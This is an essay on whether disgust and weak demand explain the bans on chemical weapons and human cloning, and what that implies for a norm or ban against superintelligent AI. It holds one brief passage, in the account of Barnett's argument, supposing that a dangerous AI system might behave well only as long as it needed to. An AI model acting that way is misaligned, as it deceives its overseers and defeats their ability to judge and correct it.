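# Moral Revulsion, Consumer Demand and the Prospects for a Norm Against Dangerous AI

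## What is the claim about revulsion, demand and AI?

Technological restraint is a decision by one or more societies not to build or use a technology they could build. People who want to slow or stop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems often cite past examples of restraint, such as chemical weapons and human cloning. Sceptics answer that AI is different because the earlier technologies disgusted people and few wanted to use them, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI and few of them find it revolting.

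Chemical weapons are toxic substances, such as mustard gas or sarin, that kill or injure through their chemical action on the body. The term also covers the shells and devices that deliver them. Human reproductive cloning means creating an embryo with an existing person's nuclear DNA and bringing it to birth, so that the child is almost a genetic copy of that person. Nearly all states have renounced chemical weapons by treaty. There is no comparable worldwide treaty on cloning, though many countries prohibit it.

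In September 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. In June of that year, in a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former British defence secretary Des Browne had asked his own government for a ban. Without appealing to disgust, Browne compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons and argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control.

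### Barnett's argument and the replies to it

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett published an essay against an indefinite pause in AI development. He thought such a pause was possible, and put the chance at between 10% and 50% that society would impose legal restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years and had no fixed end date. He objected that any country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, so maintaining it for many decades would probably require a world government with intrusive surveillance powers.

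A commenter who favoured a pause replied that a taboo could enforce it without a police state. The commenter argued that people would shun building advanced AI if the world came to believe it would probably cause human extinction, just as the number of human clones had stayed at or near zero without a police state.

The claim at issue is Barnett's answer to this. He thought a long taboo without a world government was possible but improbable. Several well-funded companies were already trying hard to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI that could cheaply automate nearly all human intellectual labour, and he doubted that companies had ever pursued cloning in that way. He thought the payoff from AGI that behaved as intended would probably be much greater than that from cloning, and would arrive much sooner. AGI is also only software, and he did not think many people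 felt disgust at GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model.

He had other reasons, which would remain even if AI were both repellent and unwanted. He roughly estimated that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas training an AGI might eventually cost about one million, after which its owner could copy it. The chips that AI runs on also run video games, so a taboo would have to extend to things that people consider harmless. He also doubted that the world would ever agree on the danger, partly because a dangerous system might behave well for as long as it needed to.

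The commenter replied that a field with powerful backers can lose its standing, since eugenics was popular in polite society until the Nazis. He said a ban would at first need to cover only very large concentrations of chips, so it would not affect gamers for a long time. He conceded that the lack of consensus was a massive problem. He thought people might come to feel disgust once AI-controlled robots could do their jobs, which he guessed might be a year or two away.

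That last reply is a forecast, and it confuses anger and fear with disgust. People who lose work to a machine may well be angry and afraid and want it restricted, but they would be treating it as a rival, not an abomination. Unemployment alone does not seem enough to cause disgust.

In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2023) predicted that job losses, sexual uses of AI (deepfake pornography, made-to-order erotic chatbots) and violent uses would together turn the public against the whole field. He expected that researchers would then leave, investors would sell, and suppliers would refuse the industry's business. Like the sceptics, Miller holds that horror at mustard gas made it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons, and that moral stigma in the 1990s did the same for the bans on cloning. He disagrees with Barnett only about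 whether AI will come to provoke a similar reaction.

A reader of the essay raised two objections. The first was that Miller's reasoning about sexual content would have predicted bans on the internet and video games. The second was that cloning is a poor analogy, because its gains are uncertain and slow, while whoever builds better AI profits from it. Miller answered that stigma works partly by changing how the public judges a technology's drawbacks and benefits, so if AGI is stigmatized, people will stop believing that its benefits are immense.

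The first objection seems right, since disgust at particular uses of a technology is usually directed at those uses and the people who sell them. Miller's answer to the second objection is harder to dismiss. If revulsion makes people value a thing less, it may be part of the reason demand for cloning is weak, so the sceptic cannot safely count revulsion and weak demand as separate causes.

Some months before this exchange, Katja Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that restraint is far more common than people in AI circles assume. Her argument does not depend on revulsion. She listed technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value and that concern about safety or ethics had drastically slowed, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food and much medical research. She also included vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that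 by her figure kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the need was plain and hardly anyone finds vaccines revolting.

Grace listed chemical weapons, one of the two standard examples, only with a "maybe", because they might not be useful. She was more impressed by the other, human cloning and genetic modification, because many countries had almost entirely avoided them without an explicit agreement to do so.

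Grace also questioned the idea that restraint on this scale requires a treaty or a world government. People all over the world avoid eating sand because eating it is in nobody's interest. Many people admire Victorian dress, but almost nobody wears it in the street because it would look odd. Norms about acceptable speech can hold even where few people believe in the reasons for them, because people who fail to condemn a violation risk being condemned themselves. Grace thought that if advanced AI is as dangerous as some researchers fear, avoiding it is partly like avoiding sand, and good information would produce much of the restraint.

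Her list supports delay better than it supports abstention, since nuclear power stations and genetically modified crops exist in large numbers. She also says that the value of what was forgone is mostly her own estimate. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a later review from her research group, AI Impacts, examined that value more closely through case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It put the possible benefit of geoengineering alone at between one and ten trillion dollars a year, against a cost a thousand times smaller, and concluded that social norms can restrain technologies of great value, especially when enforceable regulation backs them. Its chief doubt was whether anyone could have captured that value. A drug company, for example, does not collect the worth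 of the lives that an earlier vaccine would have saved. The review expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, so even evidence from people sympathetic to restraint leaves the argument from demand with some force.

### The argument in three steps

Barnett wrote a comment in a discussion thread and not a proof, but the part of it that concerns revulsion and demand comes to this:

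1. The bans on chemical weapons and human cloning depended on moral revulsion and on weak demand.
2. AI arouses little revulsion and a great deal of demand.
3. So a similar norm against AI is unlikely.

The argument works only if "depended" means that revulsion and weak demand were necessary for a ban, or at least so helpful that norms seldom form without them. If the two were merely enough together to produce a ban, a technology that lacks them might still be banned, because something else might also be enough. The two bans alone cannot show that the conditions were this important, since both conditions are supposed to have held in each case. Cases where a condition was missing would be more informative.

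It would count against step 1 if governments had other reasons for the bans, such as military judgement, legal tradition or danger to patients. So would evidence that the revulsion developed after the bans and partly because of them, or that the bans stopped eager customers. If only one of the two conditions mattered, the argument would survive in a narrower form, and the comparison with AI would have to rest on that condition alone.

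The evidence against step 2 would be people who recoil from AI, or who say they would oppose it even if it proved safe and beneficial (an attitude known as consequence insensitivity). The counter-evidence on demand would be users who would give up AI in return for very little, or who use it only because others do and would prefer that nobody had it.

Step 2 also has the problem that Barnett's example, GPT-4, was a product on sale, whereas Sanders and Browne want to prohibit superintelligence, which does not exist and so has no users. The popularity of chatbots is relevant to such a ban only indirectly, because it brings money to the companies that might build superintelligence and because lawmakers might not be able to ban superintelligence without also taking away chatbots.

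The strongest evidence against step 3 would be examples of products that governments restricted even though people loved them, or of norms that arose from fear and prudence without disgust. Restrictions that collapsed because the public would not tolerate them would support it, as would signs that worry about AI never affects how anyone votes.

### Norms, stigma, law and demand

A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group, such as states or firms, ought not to do, with disapproval for those who do it. A law is a rule that a state enforces. Either can exist without the other. For example, most drivers break some speed limits without feeling guilty, and people avoid wearing Victorian clothes even though no law forbids it.

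Stigma is a social penalty on a person or organisation for using or making something. Unlike a norm, which concerns the act, stigma affects the rest of the person's life, which is why Miller expected it to frighten off researchers and investors. He argues that stigma usually comes before law and then helps to sustain it. He cites cannabis in the United States, where the stigma faded from the 1960s onwards and many states later legalised the drug.

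A norm can also attach to breaking rules rather than to the technology itself. AI Impacts observed this with medical trials and nuclear power. A company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator would probably lose its standing among doctors, and might not survive, even though nobody regards vaccine research as immoral. A similar norm against building AI in defiance of regulation would not require revulsion at AI. Outsiders would need to be able to see when a company had broken the rules, however, and AI Impacts warned that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. It also worried that a single powerful system might endanger the whole world, so a norm as effective as the one around nuclear power would still not be good enough.

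Popular demand means how many people use a product, what they would pay to keep it, and whether they would resist losing it. A product can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, a free service may have an enormous number of users who would hardly miss it. Demand can also come from outside the general public. Barnett's remark about well-funded companies concerns investors, and the customers for chemical weapons were armies, so a technology with no consumers can still have determined buyers.

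### Three marks of a visceral taboo

A visceral taboo is a norm with three features. People feel an immediate aversion to the act, before reasoning about its effects. They refuse to weigh the act against its benefits, so offering them benefits either has no effect or makes them object more. They also condemn anyone who even proposes the act.

The second and third marks come from research on sacred values. *Thinking the unthinkable*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2003), describes these as values that a community treats as beyond comparison with ordinary goods such as money. In one scenario from this research, recounted by the Prindle Institute (2020), a hospital administrator must choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. People condemn an administrator who chooses the money, and they are also willing to punish one who saves the boy but takes a long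 time to decide.

Taboos of this kind are weaker than they sound. Tetlock pointed out that a community may say it refuses to compromise but choose otherwise, and he reported that people often accept a forbidden trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or as a tragic necessity. Outrage also varies between countries. Wastell, Wagland and Ebrahimi, in *Sacred values do not always elicit moral outrage*, found milder reactions to a scenario about a child's life in Australian and Chinese samples than Tetlock's team had found in an American one. A global norm that relied on outrage alone would therefore depend on a reaction that differs between countries and can weaken when a trade-off is redescribed.

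The public can be worried without showing any of the three marks. People who live below a dam that engineers have called unsafe may be very frightened of it and may vote to have it drained. But the sight of it does not sicken them, they would happily keep the electricity if someone repaired the wall, and they do not think the engineer who proposes a repair is a bad person. Worry about AI can take the same form. In 2025, Browne and more than 800 other public figures signed a statement asking for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public has widely consented to it. The signatories would accept superintelligence under those conditions, whereas people who hold a taboo do not set conditions for breaking it. Sanders's permanent ban looks more like a taboo, although a legislator could also support a permanent ban after weighing the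 risks.

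## Did revulsion bring about the ban on chemical weapons?

Governments took almost a century to complete the ban on chemical weapons, and they agreed to its first part before any army had a gas shell. Their reasons changed over that time, so it is hard to name one cause for the whole ban.

### From The Hague to Syria

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, a group of mostly European states declared that they would not use shells that spread asphyxiating gas. The American delegation refused to join. The declaration applied only to wars between the states that had accepted it, and it lapsed if any other state entered the war.

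On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the Allied trenches. The Allies soon used gas too, and both sides moved on to phosgene and mustard gas. The online essay *What does it take to ban a thing?* quotes a count from Politico of some 91,000 soldiers killed by gas in the war. Artillery and machine guns killed far more.

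The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their manufacture or storage. Most states joined on the condition that it would not protect anyone who broke it, so in practice it was a promise not to use gas first. The United States signed, but the Senate had not ratified the protocol when the Second World War began. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China. Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its camps. But Germany and the Western Allies never used gas against each other on the battlefield, although both had large stocks.

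Iraq used gas on a large scale during its 1980–1988 war with Iran. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans making, storing and using chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Syria had not joined when its army attacked Ghouta, a district of Damascus, with sarin on 21 August 2013. Estimates of the dead range from at least 350, in a British intelligence assessment, to 1,400, in *Emerging Trends in Chemical Weapons Usage in the Middle East*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Syria then joined the Convention under international pressure and gave up the stockpile it had declared. However, the Heritage Foundation's *Syria's Use of Chemical Weapons Demands Further U.S. Action* cites a reported attack as late as May 2019.

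### How diplomats and lobbyists made a taboo

The political scientist Richard Price thinks nothing in the nature of gas made this outcome inevitable. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) and a later book, *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, he asks why gas carries a stigma that many other new weapons escaped. A genealogy, in the sense Price takes from Nietzsche and Foucault, is a history of a moral rule written without assuming that people's present reasons for the rule explain how it began.

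Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* explains that the delegates at The Hague accepted the ban on gas shells largely because they thought it unimportant. After the First World War, chemical manufacturers in Britain and the United States wanted protective tariffs, and the gas-warfare departments wanted to keep operating in peacetime. Both groups frightened the public with exaggerated accounts of what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas repeated these accounts, so hardly anyone contradicted them, and the fear led to new calls for a ban.

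At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon and to forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of noncombatants. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, instead proposed a complete ban on first use. He was ready to settle for less, but the other delegates accepted his clause because they thought it merely repeated the Hague declaration of 1899 and the Treaty of Versailles, and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but the negotiators at Geneva adopted its clause on gas and justified it as restating an existing rule. Price and Tannenwald think that the efforts of the 1920s would probably have failed without the 1899 declaration.

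Some aversion to gas is older than any of this. According to Price's own notes, the British rejected a plan to use choking smoke during the Crimean War, in the 1850s, because they thought no honourable combatant could use it. The Hague delegates banned poison without real debate, since nobody thought the rule needed justifying. One American there noticed a tendency to attach "odium" to his country's position on gas shells.

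So the diplomats could draw on an old disgust at poison, but it was too weak to settle the matter. The Americans put up with the odium, and sixteen years later both sides were using gas. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* (Mattox 2020) describes the armies of the First World War as hating gas at first and then embracing it despite their distaste. That is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the aversion is genetic, which Price and Tannenwald attribute to the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum.

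### The argument that gas is a poor weapon

The military historian Bret Devereaux gives a simpler explanation in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), an essay on his blog. He thinks modern armies gave up gas, as they gave up bombing from zeppelins, because it does not work well enough. Gas can kill, but an army will nearly always do more damage by firing the same weight of high explosive.

Gas is of limited use to modern armies, partly because protection against it is cheap. Devereaux puts the price of a modern gas mask at about $270 and a protective suit at around $200, while a soldier's rifle costs perhaps $700. By contrast, nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. Battlefield attacks would also need many tons of gas. In 1995 a Japanese cult released about five litres of sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway, nearly ideal conditions for an attacker, and killed 12 people. Most nerve agents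 are expensive and do not keep. Mustard gas is cheaper and keeps well, but it lingers on ground that the attacker wants to cross. That is a drawback because the best modern armies win by moving faster than the defenders can react.

Gas is more useful to badly trained and badly equipped armies, which tend to fight from fixed positions against people without masks and lack the guided bombs that would work better. Devereaux points out that most use of gas since 1918 has been in wars fought by such armies, including those in Iraq and Syria.

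Devereaux's best evidence is the contrast with other weapons. The United States, Russia, China and India have all refused to join the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, which campaigners also condemn as inhumane. Yet by 2020 the United States had destroyed about 90% of its chemical stockpile, and Russia claimed to have destroyed all of its own. He concludes that states ban a weapon only after the great powers have stopped finding it useful, and that gas would return if someone invented an agent that masks and suits couldn't stop.

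This explains the Convention of the 1990s better than the treaties of the 1920s. The experts at the Washington conference wanted to keep gas, and American naval advisers recognised that their country would lose a material advantage under a ban. During the Second World War, almost every major power stockpiled tens of thousands of tons of gas. Some of that was insurance against an enemy's gas, but governments do not usually spend so heavily on a weapon they consider useless.

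### Testing the explanations on the Second World War

In Europe, practical reasons account for most of the restraint. The historian Barton Bernstein's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985) recounts that in the summer of 1944, after German flying bombs had killed some 2,700 people in Britain, Winston Churchill wanted to drench German cities with gas if it would shorten the war by a year. He told his advisers that it was absurd to consider morality and asked them for a "cold-blooded calculation". They answered that gas would divert aircraft from more effective bombing, would not be decisive, and would lead Germany to retaliate. Churchill complained but accepted their advice.

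Fear of retaliation probably restrained Hitler too. In 1942, Churchill publicly threatened to respond to German gas attacks by gassing German cities. After the war, an American army expert on chemical warfare judged that German gas could have delayed the Allied landings in France by six months. If he was right, Germany held back a weapon that would have helped it, which counts against the view that gas was never worth using.

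Price and Tannenwald ask why fear of retaliation deterred the use of gas when it did not stop either side from burning the other's cities. They think decades of treaties and declarations had marked gas as a line that nobody could cross unnoticed. They argue that the same stigma had discouraged armies from preparing properly for gas warfare, so even their unreadiness was partly an effect of the norm. They also list wars, such as the French war in Algeria, in which one side could have used gas without fear of retaliation in kind but did not.

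This reasoning is weak because almost any evidence can be made to fit it. If an army says gas is impractical, those who credit the norm can always answer that the norm made it seem so. Price and Tannenwald admit they did not study weapons for which no taboo formed, though such cases would be the best test of their account.

The Pacific war offers a cleaner test, because by the middle of 1945 retaliation was no longer much of a threat. Germany had surrendered. Japan had about 7,500 tons of chemical agents against America's 135,000, and it could not deliver them by air outside its main islands. Japanese soldiers in caves were killing many Americans, and American tests had shown that gas would work against them. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wanted to use gas, and Douglas MacArthur, who commanded in the Pacific, saw no reason not to. According to openDemocracy, a planning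 document proposed dropping more than 56,000 tons on cities before an invasion and nearly 9,000 tons on the defending troops in its first fifteen days.

Two admirals disagreed. Ernest King, the head of the navy, thought high explosive more effective pound for pound. William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, had told Franklin Roosevelt that using gas or germs would violate every Christian ethic he had ever heard of. He now reminded Marshall that Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 never to use gas first. Bernstein thinks Marshall never took his plan to the new president, Harry Truman, but the National WWII Museum's *The Horribles* reports that Truman refused it, citing Roosevelt's policy. In either account, the rule Truman inherited made gas harder to use at a time when leading generals thought it would save lives.

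Still, nobody knows whether the rule would have held, because Japan surrendered before the invasion. Bernstein suspects that a longer war would have put Truman under growing pressure to use gas. Price himself credits the taboo's survival partly to luck.

### How deep did the revulsion go?

The German army defended its first use of chlorine by saying that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. Some Americans still argued this way in the 1920s. During the Senate's debate on the Geneva Protocol, David Reed objected that the treaty would force American troops to bayonet and shell enemies whom they could otherwise blind for an hour and disarm.

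Wartime polls give a more direct measure. In March 1945 Gallup asked Americans whether they would approve of using poison gas against the Japanese if it would shorten the war. The National WWII Museum reports that 65% disapproved, down from 75% in September 1944. By June, after the battle of Okinawa, disapproval had fallen to 54%.

These figures are high for a question about defeating a hated enemy sooner. But a drop of 21 points in nine months suggests that many people were weighing the horror of gas against American deaths. Not every answer of "disapprove" reflected disgust, either, since the museum notes that some people feared retaliation and others worried about their country's reputation. And advocates of gas did not face the condemnation that a visceral taboo would bring. One newspaper headline declared "We Should Gas Japan" after heavy American losses at Tarawa in 1943, and Marshall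 could propose using gas without losing his standing.

More recent surveys show that some people respect the norm against chemical weapons only in public. In *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021) used a list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Researchers add the sensitive statement to the list for a random part of the sample, and the difference between the two groups' averages shows how many people privately agree with it. The study found that between 10% and 17% of Americans misreport their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly.

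That result weakens the claim that revulsion is universal, but it is also evidence of a norm, because people would have little reason to hide their support if others didn't disapprove of it. The same researchers, writing for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), warned that a future security crisis could lead people to express that support openly, much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 led the American government to erode the norm against torture.

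### Testing the explanations on Syria

Devereaux's explanation fits the Syrian government's decision to use gas well. Bashar al-Assad's army was short of men and modern munitions, and often relied on barrels filled with explosives and scrap metal. The civilians it was besieging had no masks. According to CSIS, Assad's attacks showed that chemical weapons are militarily effective, and Engelsberg Ideas' *Chemical weapons and war* claims that the Ghouta attack halted a rebel advance when Assad was close to defeat. Devereaux's explanation allows for this, because he expects gas to remain attractive in wars between weak armies.

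The reaction abroad is harder to explain by the usefulness of gas. Price (2013) observed in *The World's Red Line* that more than 100,000 people had already died in the war, yet it was gas that moved the United States and others to act. Both sides in Syria also denied using it. Writing two months after Ghouta, Price took the denials and the outcry as signs that the attack had reinforced the taboo.

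That verdict came too soon. Reports of gas attacks continued for years, and the lowest estimates put the number during the war at about 50. In 2022, Schwartz, Chu and Blair wrote in *What Americans (Really) Believe About Chemical Weapons* that the norm "has not had a good decade". Assad's denials show that he knew of the norm and saw some advantage in appearing to respect it, but they did not protect the people he was attacking.

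Law, as well as horror, probably contributed to the outcry over Syria. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Norm Enforcement*, German asks why governments responded to the use of sarin in Syria differently from every earlier violation, and points to the Convention. Gas was just as horrible when Iraq used it in the 1980s, but by 2013 there was a treaty for Syria to join and an international organisation to oversee the destruction of its stocks.

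### Who wanted chemical weapons?

For a time, armies spent heavily on chemical weapons. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, which also made incendiaries and flamethrowers, received about $1.5 million a year until the mid-1930s and a billion dollars in 1942. Demand for chemical weapons eventually weakened because armies could use high explosives instead for most purposes, and after 1945 the strongest states also had nuclear weapons.

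Consumers, by contrast, had almost nothing to lose. The Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose, so a factory may make chlorine to purify water but not to gas soldiers. The chemical industry gave up one kind of government order and kept the rest of its business. The sceptic is right that the public did not have to give up anything it enjoyed, but this depended on how the negotiators defined a chemical weapon, since a ban on chlorine itself would have affected millions of people.

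### Did the ban help to create the revulsion?

Churchill observed in 1944 that a weapon's moral standing had little to do with its effects. In the First World War, he wrote, everyone had used gas without complaint from the Church, while bombing open cities was regarded as forbidden. Now everyone bombed cities as a matter of course. He compared the change to changing fashions in women's skirt lengths. He was wrong that nobody had complained about gas, but by 1944 air forces were killing far more civilians than gas had in the First World War.

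Price makes a similar comparison in BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, a broadcast interview. People got used to pictures of civilians killed by bombing, he says, but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. The longer armies went without using gas, the more firmly people believed that nobody ever should. At a US Senate hearing in 1990, one argument against Iraq's chemical weapons was that even Hitler had not used gas in battle. Nobody present knew why he had not. He probably feared retaliation, but people had come to treat his restraint as evidence that gas was uniquely wicked.

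Arguments in favour of gas also became harder to make. In the 1920s, Reed could tell the Senate that gas was the humane choice. When Iraq finally admitted in 1988 that it had used gas, its leaders pleaded self-defence rather than claiming that gas was humane, and said they supported the general prohibition.

Researchers have used statistics to try to separate the norm's influence from that of deterrence. One study credited the norm with the decline in chemical warfare between states. *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, a reply in the same journal, found that the study used inaccurate data and neglected alternative explanations, and concluded that the question remains open.

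The history does not support the sceptic's claim that the ban depended on revulsion, if that means disgust had to be strong before governments would act. Dislike of poison helped at the start, and the horror of the trenches helped in the 1920s. But the delegates of 1899 agreed partly out of indifference, and much of today's revulsion developed after the rule was in place. The absence of strong disgust at a technology is therefore weak evidence that no norm against it can form.

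The sceptic has a stronger case about demand. Governments accepted limits on using gas while some of their own advisers still valued it, and Roosevelt's promise held, at least for a while, despite opposition from generals who thought it was causing more deaths. But those limits let every army keep its stocks. The great powers agreed to destroy their chemical arsenals only in the 1990s, after decades of failing to find a use for them.

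## Did revulsion and weak demand stop human cloning?

Human cloning fits the sceptic's account better than chemical weapons do, because most people condemned it before anyone is known to have tried it. In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a lamb they had cloned from an adult sheep. They removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from an unfertilised egg and replaced it with the nucleus of a cell from the adult's mammary gland. Nobody had cloned an adult mammal before, and there was no obvious reason the method could not work with a person.

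### The reaction to Dolly

Judith Daar's *The Prospect of Human Cloning* (2003) reports a Gallup poll taken the day after the announcement, in which 88% of Americans thought human cloning would be morally wrong and 6% thought it would be acceptable. Within ten days President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for research on cloning people, although the government was not funding any. He also gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of 18 scientists and laypeople, 90 days to advise him.

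The commission took a milder position than the public did. It concluded that cloning a child was unacceptable "at this time" and asked Congress for a ban that would expire after three to five years unless renewed. According to Daar, danger to the child was the only objection the members could all agree on. Senator Christopher Bond was disappointed, because he had wanted them to call cloning "wrong, period". Pimple (1998), in *The Ethics of Human Cloning and the Fate of Science*, infers from the wording that the commission did not think cloning wrong in itself. That may go too far, since a panel divided on that question would have chosen the same words.

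Congress has never passed a ban on human cloning, even though both parties wanted one. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, part of a report by opponents of cloning, traces the failure to a dispute about research. Scientists hoped to clone human embryos and take stem cells from them, which destroys the embryos. Most Republicans wanted to outlaw creating cloned embryos for any purpose, while most Democrats wanted to outlaw only placing one in a womb. The House passed the broader ban by 265 votes to 162 in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected the narrower ban by 213 votes to 204.

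State laws on cloning varied. California imposed a five-year moratorium in 1997 and made it permanent in 2002. By the time of The New Atlantis's survey, seven states had banned all human cloning and ten had banned only cloning to produce children. More than half had no cloning law, including Oregon, where scientists first successfully cloned human embryos in 2013.

Many other countries acted faster, and more than thirty had banned all forms of human cloning by 2005. That year the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration calling on governments to do the same. Only 84 countries, fewer than half of the members, voted for it. Britain, India and South Korea voted against it. Opposing the declaration did not mean supporting cloned babies, because it also covered cloning embryos for research, which Britain had explicitly legalised in 2001.

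This record makes it hard to credit the bans alone with the absence of human clones. In much of the United States, a doctor could have tried to clone someone without breaking any law written for the purpose. However, in 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, announced that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. The agency announced this only in a letter to the boards that oversee medical research, and did not follow it up. But such letters can be effective. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Mainstreaming Reproductive Genetic Innovation* (2022) describes people and organisations that were already providing other experimental reproductive techniques in the United States and stopped when they received similar letters.

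### Kass's defence of disgust

The best-known argument for a ban came from Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher at the University of Chicago. His essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass 1998), first published in a magazine in 1997, begins with words he heard people use about cloning, such as "grotesque" and "revolting". Kass concedes that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it".

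Kass's examples are incest between father and daughter, sex with animals and eating human flesh. Few people could fully explain why these are wrong, even where everyone involved consents, but nobody thinks this makes their horror suspect. Someone who explained the wrongness of incest only by the risk of inbreeding would seem to have missed the point. Kass puts cloning in the same class. He concludes that widespread horror is evidence of a real violation, and that those who call it superstition bear the burden of proof.

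Kass also gives reasons that do not depend on disgust. The first attempts would be dangerous experiments on a child who could not consent. The child would grow up with the genotype of an earlier person, and people would compare the two. Choosing a child's whole genetic makeup would turn having children into a kind of manufacture and give parents too much power over what their children became.

The standard objection is that disgust has too bad a record to deserve this trust. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib in 2009, lists vaccination, dissection, interracial marriage and in vitro fertilisation among the things people once found repugnant. He suggests discounting disgust at something when it is unfamiliar, it involves the inside of the body, other people encourage the reaction, and people easily get used to it. He thinks cloning meets all four conditions.

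Some of Caplan's readers replied that he had confused squeamishness with the moral horror Kass was writing about. A person can feel faint at the sight of a syringe without thinking that injections are wrong. The reply works against some of Caplan's examples but not against his example of interracial marriage, which many people sincerely believed to be immoral. Caplan's last condition is also only a guess for cloning, because people have had no human clones to get used to.

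Both men were arguing about whether disgust is a good guide to right and wrong. Even if Caplan is right that it is a bad one, disgust could still have prevented cloning, so its strength and duration matter more here.

### What the polls measure

Americans' opposition to human cloning has lasted. Gallup has asked about the morality of cloning humans almost every year since 2001, when 7% found it acceptable. That figure rose to 16% in 2018, then fell to 9% in May 2026, when 86% called cloning humans morally wrong. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* (2026) places it among the least accepted of the 20 behaviours in the survey, alongside extramarital affairs, with little difference between the parties. Over the same period, Americans became more accepting of most of the other behaviours.

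These figures measure moral disapproval, which is not quite the same as disgust. Gallup does not ask people to assume that cloning is safe, so the 86% may include some who mainly fear that the child would be deformed. The series therefore cannot show how many people would object regardless of the consequences.

Answers to another set of Gallup questions suggest that the public's refusal to weigh benefits is limited to cloning babies. Only 8% favoured cloning intended to result in the birth of a human being, but 59% favoured cloning human organs or body parts for transplants, and 51% favoured cloning cells from adults for medical research. Support fell to 34% when the cells came from embryos. A majority would be unlikely to favour cloning organs if the idea of copying human tissue were enough to sicken people.

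Some people defended cloning without becoming outcasts, which is evidence against a full visceral taboo. Two bioethicists testified in its favour before Clinton's commission, and Kass complained that members of his own profession had become its most articulate defenders. A few years later the law professor Kerry Macintosh published a book arguing that bans on cloning violate the American constitution. BioEdge's *Cloning Ban Unconstitutional, Says California Academic* reports that the bioethicist Arthur Caplan (not the Caplan whose argument appears above) praised the book, though he called it "courageous", which suggests he thought its author was taking a risk.

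### Was cloning simply too dangerous?

The Roslin team transferred 277 nuclei into eggs, but only 29 of the resulting embryos developed far enough to implant, and only one lamb was born alive. As late as 2010, only 1% to 3% of the cloned animal embryos that scientists transferred to females led to live births, according to The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*. Many of the animals that survived were unhealthy. The rate of defects varied widely between studies and species, but it was about 44% or more in half of the studies of cattle. The New Atlantis was campaigning for a ban, but scientists who supported research on cloned embryos also thought it was dangerous to make babies this way.

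In 2002 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences called reproductive cloning dangerous and likely to fail. It recommended a legal ban, with a review within five years, but approved the use of cloned embryos to obtain stem cells. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, whose members might have made money by offering cloning, had decided in 2000 that doctors could not ethically offer it. Its reasons were that nobody knew whether cloning was safe, the ethical questions needed more study, and infertile couples had other ways to have children.

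Fear of harming a child is probably enough to explain why no reputable clinic tried cloning in the early years, when the procedure nearly always failed. It explains less well why the public has remained opposed. In January 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys, which are much closer to humans than sheep are. In Gallup's next poll, that May, acceptance of human cloning had risen only from 14% to 16%. It then fell, although the technique was improving. If safety had been most people's main objection, news of progress might have changed more minds, though perhaps few people had followed the science.

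### Were there any customers?

Arthur Caplan predicted in *What If Anything Is Wrong with Cloning a Human Being?* (2003) that cloning would be of little importance. He thought people lost interest once they understood what it could do, though he did not consider it especially immoral. A tycoon who cloned himself would get a son who might prefer the violin to the family business. A couple who cloned a dead child would get a baby who resembled that child but had different experiences and a different personality.

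Even Kass expected few customers at first. Cloning would require repeated surgery to collect eggs and many women willing to carry the embryos, and he noted that nearly everyone who could conceive in the usual way would prefer to. He worried more about the tens of thousands of people already attending fertility clinics in the United States, for whom cloning would take little extra effort once the success rate improved.

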